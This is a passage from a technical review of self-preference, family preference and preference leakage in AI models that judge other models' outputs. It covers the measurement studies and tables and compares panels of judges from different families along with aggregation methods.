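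Adding references raised self-preference in four of these judges and lowered it in the other four. People wrote the references, so a judge's preference for its own reference can't explain the increases. The measure compares judges with one another, so some of the changes may come entirely from the other judges. For example, leaving LLaVA-1.5 out of the calculation raises Qwen2.5-VL's score with references from 0.49 to 0.93. A developer who adds references to reduce self-preference should therefore measure it before and after.

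### References for training labels

Shi and colleagues also used references to make preference data. They had DeepSeek-V3 write reference answers to 60,000 prompts, for about $40, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate them. The resulting model wrote five responses to each prompt and judged all ten possible pairs with access to the reference. Shi and colleagues then used the best and worst responses for direct preference optimisation. Each prompt needed only one reference for all ten comparisons, so the added cost was small.

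For comparison, the researchers also trained models on labels from the same judge without references, and on labels from ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a response shares with the reference. The table shows the results on two benchmarks, length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 |
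| Word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| Judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |

The judge with references produced the best training labels. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also improved when its judge used references, by 4.9 points on AlpacaEval and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. The advantage was substantial for both models on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, it was still considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen.

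Word overlap did almost as well as the judge without references on Arena-Hard, although it measures only resemblance. Arena-Hard contains many coding and mathematics problems, where good answers have much in common. Overlap helped far less on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended prompts. The judge with references did more than match words, but its labels could still have favoured DeepSeek-V3's style.

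Both responses in each pair came from the model that was judging them, so a constant self-preference bonus would cancel out. A bias towards responses that resemble the reference would not, because one response usually resembles it more than the other. Training on such labels can therefore move a model towards the reference author's habits as well as its knowledge. The benchmark scores can't separate the two, since GPT-4 models awarded them and may favour the same habits. Human ratings of the trained models, together with length and style scores for the labels, would show how much of the gain came from better quality.

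## Studies that cross judges with generators to measure self-preference

One judge's verdicts can't show whether it overrates its own responses or writes good ones. Researchers therefore have several models answer the same prompts and then judge all the answers. The results form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each generator (the model that wrote the responses). The diagonal holds each judge's ratings of text from its own model or family. If judges favour such text, these ratings should be higher than the rest of the table would predict.

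### Why a strong model looks biased

Each figure in this invented table is the share of comparisons that a generator's responses win. Every row averages 50%, because each win for one generator is a loss for another.

| Judge | Strong model's responses | Middling model's responses | Weak model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Middling model | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Weak model | 65% | 45% | 40% |

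Comparing the figures within a row gives a misleading picture of self-preference. The strong model gives its own responses 70% and the others 40% on average, so it seems to favour itself by 30 points, but the middling model's verdicts match it exactly. The weak model gives its own responses 40% and the others 55%, so it seems to underrate its own responses, but it gives them 10 points more than either of the other judges does.

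Comparing the figures within a column avoids this mistake, because the responses stay the same and only the judge changes. A smaller error remains, because the extra 10 points that the weak judge gives its own responses come from the other two generators. As a result, the strong judge gives its own responses 2.5 points more than the other judges do on average, although it has no bias.

### Four open families

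Awuni and colleagues made both comparisons with judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each of the four judges compared all six pairings of the families' responses to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A verdict that reversed when the order changed counted as half a win for each side. Judges rated responses from other models in their own family but never their own responses, so the study can detect family preference but not self-preference.

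| Family | Own judge's support for it | Other judges' support for it | Difference within the column | Own judge's support for other families | Difference within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | 48.6% | +5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | 46.0% | +16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | 48.6% | +5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | 50.1% | −0.4 |

The differences within the rows mostly reflect quality, and their correlation with the models' estimated strength is 0.95. They make Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look neutral. Within the columns, Qwen and Yi favour their own families equally. The four lifts range from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and average 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

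Llama's lift may come more from the other judges' bias than from its own. If each judge's extra support for its own family is taken equally from the other three families, about 2 of Llama's 3.4 points come from the other judges favouring their own families. Under the same assumption, Gemma's own bias is about 7 points, and Qwen's and Yi's are about 6 points each.

The average lift was positive in all 72 combinations of tie rule, prompt source and judge size, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

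Two annotators also compared 400 pairs, without knowing which models had written them, to check whether the family judges' preferences reflected real differences in quality. They agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which had complete data. On those 248 pairs, the family effect was 0.370 in log-odds before adjusting for the human labels and 0.382 after. The quality differences that the annotators saw therefore explained none of the effect, although the annotators agreed only moderately and could have missed subtle differences.

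The judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped, more than random noise alone can produce. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. Since a reversed pair gives equal support to both families, position bias also hides family preference. Gemma has the largest lift even though it chose the same response in both orders on only about a fifth of its pairs.

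### Text the judge finds predictable

The responses carried no author names, so something in the text itself must have influenced the judges' choices. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour predictable text, meaning text whose words they assign a high probability. Four of the six older open models they tested favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little further difference whether the judge had written the response.

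Awuni and colleagues found a similar link between families. They measured the probability that each judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of a response. The typical token had a probability of about 50% in text from the judge's own family and 25% in other text. When they added predictability to their regression, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Shared training data could make a response both easier for the judge to predict and closer to what the judge has learned to reward. A direct test would change how predictable a response is while keeping its quality fixed.

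If predictability causes self-preference, it could also bias labels on pairs of responses from a single model, since one response will usually be more predictable to the judge than the other.

### A taste that five models share

Judges may also favour model-written text in general. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) separated this preference from self-preference by reanalysing 21,828 choices from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each described products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and a human-written one, with each pair shown in both orders.

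The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people did so only 36% of the time.

The premium for a judge's own text was much smaller. On average, the models chose their own text over the human version 1.9 percentage points more often than they chose one another's. The premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. Żatuchin then tried all 120 ways of pairing judges with generators, and 17 gave a premium at least as large (p = 0.14).

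This design had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point premium and an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point premium, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It provided almost no evidence about family preference, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same developer. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to the company's business.

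The figures in the table varied about four times as much as random sampling of independent choices would produce. For example, when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs, it chose them 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Treating every choice as independent would have made the premium look highly significant (z = 3.9). Collecting more choices doesn't remove this variation, so adding models helps more. Żatuchin calculates that eight models with 200 choices per cell could detect a 5-point premium about as reliably as five models with 3,000.

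Position bias could also have hidden self-preference in a single cell. Llama chose by position alone on 72% of the items that included its own product descriptions and 26% of the others, which made it appear to disfavour its own text by 19.5 points. On items where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own by 1.9 points.

The average lift of 6.7 points in Awuni and colleagues' study and the 1.9-point premium here are both the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. Part of the gap arises because extra support for one family in Awuni and colleagues' table lowers the figures for the others, which raises the difference by a third. Without this effect, their average would be about 5 points. The rest of the gap may arise because any model's text may seem familiar to a judge when the opponent is human writing, which leaves less room for the judge's own text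 to stand out. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies also used different models.

A shared bias toward model-written text should matter little when models wrote both responses in a preference pair, because it favors both. But a judge comparing a human-written answer with a model's may label the model's better even when people would disagree.

### Human scores and gold judgments

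Crossing judges with generators compares judges only with one another, so it cannot show which judge is right. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human scores as an outside standard in *Play Favorites*. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, and both the models and trained annotators scored all 5,364 responses. A regression predicted each judge's score from the human score and the judge's general leniency, with separate terms for responses from the judge itself and from its model family.

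GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the human scores would predict, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not, which fits the small bias that remains for Llama after the adjustment above. Llama 3 8B underrated its own responses, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The biases were only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most scores fell between 0.9 and 1, so the bias could change the ranking of two strong models.

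This method assumes that people and judges share the same tastes in style. If a judge likes bullet points more than people do, and its own responses contain many, the regression will count part of its style bias as self-preference. Adding a term for length barely changed the results, but the study did not add one for formatting.

Measures of self-preference that use human labels can also mislead if they ignore how often people prefer each side's responses. Wataoka and colleagues gave GPT-4 a self-preference score of 0.52, the gap between its 94.5% agreement with people when they preferred its response and its 42.5% agreement when they preferred the other. But people preferred GPT-4's response on about 88% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so on about 90%, a difference of only 2 percentage points. A person who chose GPT-4's responses as often as the human labels did, and disagreed with those labels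 as often as GPT-4 did, would still score about 0.41.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used votes from three outside models as gold judgments, or stand-ins for the true quality of each response. The gold judgments agreed with human judgments on 74 of 100 pairs. The paper measures self-preference as how often a judge chooses its own response minus how often the gold judgments choose that response.

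Qwen2.5-72B chose its own responses over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the gold judgments favoured Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated itself. Qwen seems slightly biased towards itself only when compared with Llama, which chose Qwen's responses 50.0% of the time.

The largest biases in *Beyond the Surface* came from small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own responses 41.7 points more often than the gold judgments did, while for Qwen2.5-14B the gap was only 2.1 points. But a judge that guesses will choose its own responses about half the time, however bad they are, so a weak judge can look heavily biased towards its own responses even if it neither recognises nor prefers them.

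### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Questions with known answers give a firmer standard for measuring self-preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

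When strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics question, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. If a model's answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, a judge that always chose its own answer, without comparing the two, would be right 96% of the time.

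The 86% figure may not reflect self-preference either. A judge that gets a problem wrong may also favor another model's response that makes the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's losing response with another model's losing response and comparing how much probability the judge gave each one against the better response. Across 37,448 pairs, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and about half the cases remained statistically significant.

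The table shows several of their results, including some from open-ended tasks where model judgments decided which response was better.

| Judge and task | Support for its own losing response | Support for another model's losing response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
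| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B gave both kinds of losing response about 50%, as a judge guessing at random would. Its large bias in *Beyond the Surface*, which supplied the responses for this test, was therefore not self-preference.

The 89.6% average understates the problem in some strong judges because it includes negative differences, such as GPT-4's, which offset positive ones elsewhere. More than a third of the original figure remains for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics and for Llama 3.3-70B on factual questions, although the Qwen result comes from only 20 questions. The results were similar when the replacement gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so agreement with the judge's own answer probably doesn't explain the remainder.

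The two studies differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and models trained to reason at length did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects after subtracting judges' support for other models' wrong answers, and self-preference often rose in Qwen judges. Reasoning may help a judge find mistakes without making it stricter about its own mistakes than about another model's.

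### Twenty judges and pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality fixed without human labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 models' responses to 100 prompts on a 10-point scale, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often each judge chose its own response regardless of which response came first. From this they subtracted how often the judge chose a designated response regardless of order when other models had written both responses.

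Eight judges favoured their own outputs, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. Stronger judges were not reliably fairer. Self-preference scores ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

The researchers argue that the subtraction removes general preferences for length and style, but it can't remove them fully. A judge that prefers long responses and writes long ones will often choose its own. In pairs written by other models, however, the designated response is as likely to be shorter as longer, so the judge's length preference averages out there, and the subtraction doesn't remove it from the score. LongCat's high score could therefore reflect a style that many judges like, and Claude's low score a style that many dislike. Comparing how the other 19 judges rated the same responses would test this.

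Yang and colleagues also asked four judges with high scores to choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average. Since their measure of self-preference can include style bias, the procedure may have reduced style bias instead.

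### Preference leakage by degree of relatedness

A judge can favour another model that was trained on the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate student models to imitate each set of answers, then had the original models judge the students against one another.

The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same student, which holds quality fixed. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The score averages this excess over the two judges' students.

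The next table shows the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, according to how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Model trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Model trained on the judge's answers to different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
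| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

An extra generation of training barely weakened the preference. In the second and third rows, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a new student, and the judge still strongly favoured the new student. Sharing a developer had less effect, but the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and weaker, so noisier verdicts could have lowered their score.

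The pairing of GPT-4o and Llama had average leakage scores of only −0.1% and 1.7%, depending on the student model, while every pairing with Gemini scored at least 16%. GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar writing, in which case each would rate the other's student as highly as its own.

The judges apparently did not need to recognise their students' responses to favour them. They identified those responses only 30% to 53% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. A small classifier trained for the task sorted the three students' responses correctly 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing did differ detectably.

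Training a model to imitate a judge's responses transferred much more of the judge's preferences than training it on the judge's labels. Li and colleagues also trained models on human-written answers, sampled two responses to each prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini label the better one for direct preference optimisation. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. The labels could reward only features that already differed between the model's two responses, whereas imitation copies the judge's wording and layout directly. Using the same judge for labelling and final evaluation is still likely to inflate the result somewhat.

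### Rewriting responses into one style

If style causes much of these biases, rewriting both responses in the same style before judging should reduce them. *Beyond the Surface* tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. The figures show how much more often each judge chose its own response than the gold judgments did.

| Judge | Style | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
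|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Rewriting removed between 30% and 61% of the measured bias. Some of that reduction may be an artefact, because DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B and could have improved Llama's responses while rewriting them. The gold judgments would then favour those responses more often, which would shrink the measured bias even if the judge's behaviour stayed the same.

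Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to rewrite their student models' responses, removing one kind of feature at a time. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For students of Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Tone, sentence rhythm and layout therefore seem to matter more than word choice, but most of the leakage in the second pairing remained after each rewrite.

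Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels on pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's errors favoured the related model by 17.8 points. Paraphrasing the responses did not reduce this bias (18.7 points), and neither did a warning in the prompt (18.3). Having GPT-4 reason first reduced it slightly, to 15.6 points. Only an adjustment that used held-out examples reduced it substantially, to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing may have preserved whatever features GPT-4 favoured, or GPT-4 may have favoured the content itself.

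Rewriting also creates a mismatch in preference data, because the judge compares the rewritten responses but training normally uses the originals. If one original is clear and the other is badly organised, rewriting may hide a difference that readers care about, and the label will then not reflect it.

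## Measurements of panels drawn from different model families

Rewriting responses weakens a judge's preference for those from its own model family. A panel instead keeps the responses unchanged and adds votes from judges in other families. It might make fewer errors than a single judge, and it might reduce any one family's influence on the labels, but it can do either without the other.

### The 2024 case for a panel

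In 2024, many developers used GPT-4 as their only judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) tested whether a panel of three cheaper models could replace it: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On factual questions, each judge marked an answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a human-written reference, and the panel took the majority verdict. On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, each judge compared a model's response with a baseline response on a five-point scale, and the panel averaged the scores.

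The first three columns show Cohen's kappa between the judge and human annotators on sets of factual questions. The last column shows the rank correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
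| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column and cost seven to eight times less. Its lead over its best member was much smaller on the factual questions, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than Haiku. GPT-4 also had a poor prompt for this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge instead of only comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725, closing almost three quarters of the gap to the panel.

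The panel was also more even-handed. On questions that require several steps, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to each model with the accuracy human annotators assigned to it. The differences between the two had a standard deviation of 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On one of the two datasets, every model that also served as a judge gave itself a higher score than any other judge gave it.

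### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli's panel, which had only 2.2 effective votes, was larger and newer. Its nine judges came from seven families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges also compared pairs from RewardBench, where one response is known to be better. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items.

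| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction comes from simulating judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of those, so even unanimous labels can contain many errors.

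Some of this correlation comes from hard items, which mislead people as well as models, even when they answer separately. Kohli estimated that ten labels drawn at random from people's answers carry only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. That range is a fairer standard for the nine judges than nine effective votes, and they reach about half of it. On RewardBench, position may also contribute, because all nine judges favoured the first response. Swapping positions would remove that source of shared error, but the correlation is nearly as high on the sentence tasks, which have no response slots.

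Choosing judges from different families did little to make their errors independent. On MNLI, errors correlated at 0.437 between the two OpenAI judges and 0.435 between the two Meta judges, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, since the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The gap between same-family and cross-family correlations was wider on RewardBench, at 0.109, but with only two same-family pairs, the gap is imprecise on both benchmarks.

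Adding judges to a panel does not ensure many more independent votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three sentence tasks and found that they amounted to only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The spread of the 32 judges' answers estimated how people would divide on an item about as accurately as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would.

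### Weighting the votes and choosing the judges

Kohli weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy on other items with known labels. This raised panel accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and changed nothing on the other three datasets. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were nearly equal and could rarely overturn a majority.

Weights that also accounted for the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree, without using correct labels, gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lost 1.3 on MNLI.

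Asking the judges to reason first raised the mean correlation between their errors on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456, and reduced effective votes to 1.94 and panel accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that the judges reason in similar ways and so reach the same wrong answers more often. Reasoning first helped several single judges in Soumik's tests, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that improves one judge will also improve a panel.

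A developer could instead use the best single judge, but finding it requires correct labels. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third there and first on SNLI and RewardBench. Picking one of the nine judges at random for MNLI would give an expected accuracy of 67.5%, which is 4.5 points below the panel's. The panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone with no labels, which fits the 2024 results, but someone with a small labelled sample may be able to find a better single judge.

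Labels can also improve the panel itself. Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, on the three sentence tasks and a set of online comments. The five or seven most accurate judges never formed the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with judges ranked 15th or lower raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors more varied. The strong judges that were replaced had mostly duplicated the others. However, Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same 1,000 items, so these gains of one to eleven items could shrink on new data.

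### Diluting a family's preference

A panel can weaken one family's influence even when the panel's accuracy doesn't improve. Suppose five models, one from each of families A to E, write equally good responses, so each should win half its comparisons. The panel has one judge from each family except E. Each judge is neutral except that it gives its own family 6.7 points too much support, the average lift that Awuni and colleagues measured.

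When A's response meets E's, A's judge supports A 56.7% of the time and the other three do so 50% of the time. The panel's average is:

(56.7 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 51.7%

The lift has shrunk by three quarters, to 1.7 points. When A meets B, their judges' preferences cancel and the average is 50%. E has no judge to cancel anyone's preference, so it gets 48.3% against all four opponents. This table shows each model's average support across its opponents:

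| Who judges | A | B, C and D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's judge alone | 56.7% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Panel of A, B, C and D | 50.4% | 50.4% | 48.3% |
| Panel without judges related to either response | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The panel removes most of A's advantage, but E does exactly as badly as when A's judge worked alone. E now loses slightly to four opponents instead of heavily to one. Training on this panel's labels would push a model slightly away from E's writing style.

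The preferences of A and B cancel only if they are equally strong. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the lifts ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, so a four-judge average would still favour Gemma over Llama by about 1.3 points. A majority vote also dilutes a family preference less than an average does. If the votes are independent and a coin toss settles ties, A's advantage over E is 2.5 points instead of 1.7, because A's judge casts the deciding vote fairly often. If the other three judges always agree, A's judge cannot change the result and the advantage disappears. Correlated judges can therefore dilute a family preference well while adding little accuracy.

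None of this affects a preference that every judge shares. When one model wrote both responses in a pair, a constant family bonus already cancels, so a developer has less reason to accept a panel's extra errors.

### Leaving out related judges

Under the stricter rule in the last row of the table, no judge labels a pair that contains a response from its own family. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) applied a version of this rule to scores for single responses, using judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Excluding judges from each response's own family changed no rankings and moved scores by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

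This is a weak test of whether the rule is needed, because the main comparisons involved only three models, two from OpenAI and one small Llama model, and differences in quality mostly produced large gaps between them. Apartsin and Aperstein also estimated how much more an OpenAI judge favoured GPT-4o-mini over a rival than the other judges did. The estimate was +0.04 for clinical questions and −0.04 for both legal and drug-interaction questions, so they found no consistent family preference for the rule to remove.

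Excluding judges from scoring their own family's responses can introduce another bias, because different judges then score different responses. Suppose three judges score every response 0.8 and a stricter one scores every response 0.6. The full panel's average is 0.75 for every response, but responses from the strict judge's family average 0.80 once that judge is excluded. Comparing two responses directly avoids this problem, since a judge's general strictness affects both, but judges may still apply different criteria. If the excluded judge was the only one that penalized padding, longer responses will do better on the pairs that involve its family.

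The rule also depends on knowing which models are related. A model from another company may have been trained on a judge's outputs, as the student models in the preference leakage experiments were.

### Opposite and shared tastes

Length bias can cancel within a panel if some judges favour long responses and others favour short ones. Apartsin and Aperstein found this in a panel of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models. The correlation between length and score was −0.177 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and +0.234 for SmolLM2, but only +0.010 for the panel's average score. The cancellation depended on which judges were in the panel, and two of the four were very weak. By contrast, the average of Soumik's five length scores is +0.18 on pairs where the extra text adds no facts.

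Agreement among the judges on a panel can also help identify faulty ones. When Apartsin and Aperstein added three deliberately broken judges to a panel of four, the correlation between the average score and benchmark measures of quality fell from 0.238 to 0.126. Weighting each judge by its agreement with the rest brought the correlation back to 0.228. But when a panel had four good judges and five bad ones that shared the same error, the weighting favoured the bad judges and reversed the ranking. If most judges on a panel favour long responses, this method will give less weight to a judge that doesn't.

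In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky address the simpler case of a few failing judges. They prove that one corrupted judge can bias ordinary score averaging without limit, and propose a more robust way to combine scores. The bias is limited when each judge casts a single vote for one of two responses. On a panel of four, a judge that switches its vote moves the average by 25 points. A robust rule discounts unusual judges, so it does not protect against a preference that most of the panel shares.

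### Judges that discuss

Judges can read and criticise one another's verdicts instead of voting separately. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge score two responses and explain its scores. A critic that was encouraged to disagree then replied, and the judge could revise its verdict. The table shows how often the final verdict on MT-Bench pairs stayed the same when the two responses swapped positions.

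| Judge | Critic | No debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3-70B | 79.3% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen1.5-32B, modified | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |

Debate between unmodified models made verdicts less consistent in all nine pairings that the researchers tested, and further rounds did not restore consistency. The modified Qwen critic in the last row processes both responses so that their order does not matter. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent with this critic than alone.

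Consistency also fell when the researchers lengthened one response, falsely told the judge that most people preferred one, or asked it to reason first. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But any changed verdict lowers consistency, so the drop could also mean that arguing with a critic made the judge's decisions more random, which would not be a reason to use debate for labelling either.

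A meta-judge, which reads several independent verdicts and then chooses one or writes its own, did better. Its overall consistency stayed within about two points of a single judge's. With four verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second dataset, while pools of two verdicts generally did worse than a single judge. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, and a meta-judge has no obvious way to detect a length bias that all four verdicts share.

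### Separating quality from a shared taste

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove shared tastes statistically. They assume that a few hidden factors drive the judges' scores: the quality of the response, and confounders such as length or style that affect several judges at once. The method for numerical scores works in four steps:

1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the others are taken into account.
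2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a simple part, for hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality.
4. Weight the judges by their connection to that factor and combine their scores.

For votes and other discrete labels, a second version sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed, then estimates the factors from how the groups vary together. Across 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges, which would take an error rate of 20% down to about 14.6%.

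The third step assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation. If a dataset's responses differ a lot in length but little in quality, and every judge likes length, the strongest factor could be length. CARE would then produce cleaner labels of length rather than quality. Zhao and colleagues recommend using a small set of human-rated examples when this assumption is doubtful.

Their proof for numerical scores also requires the judges' links to quality and to each confounder to be orthogonal, meaning that the products of each judge's two links sum to zero across the panel. If every judge responds positively to quality, some judges must favour the confounder and others must penalise it. The proof still holds for small departures from orthogonality, but a panel whose members all favour long responses departs from it considerably. In the extreme case, where every judge weighs quality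 and length in the same proportion, the scores reflect only a weighted sum of the two, and no method can separate them without outside information.

Kohli expects correlated judges to limit such methods too, but did not test CARE. The reported gains show that CARE can help on some datasets. A developer still needs at least a few human labels to check whether the strongest factor in a new dataset is quality.

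### Training judges on one another's answers

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Genii, a method that trains the judges themselves. Several models each write up to five answers to a prompt, and Genii scores each answer by how similar its meaning is to the other models' answers. The most and least similar answers form a preference pair, and every model is trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The models learn to answer more like the group, and the researchers then test them as judges.

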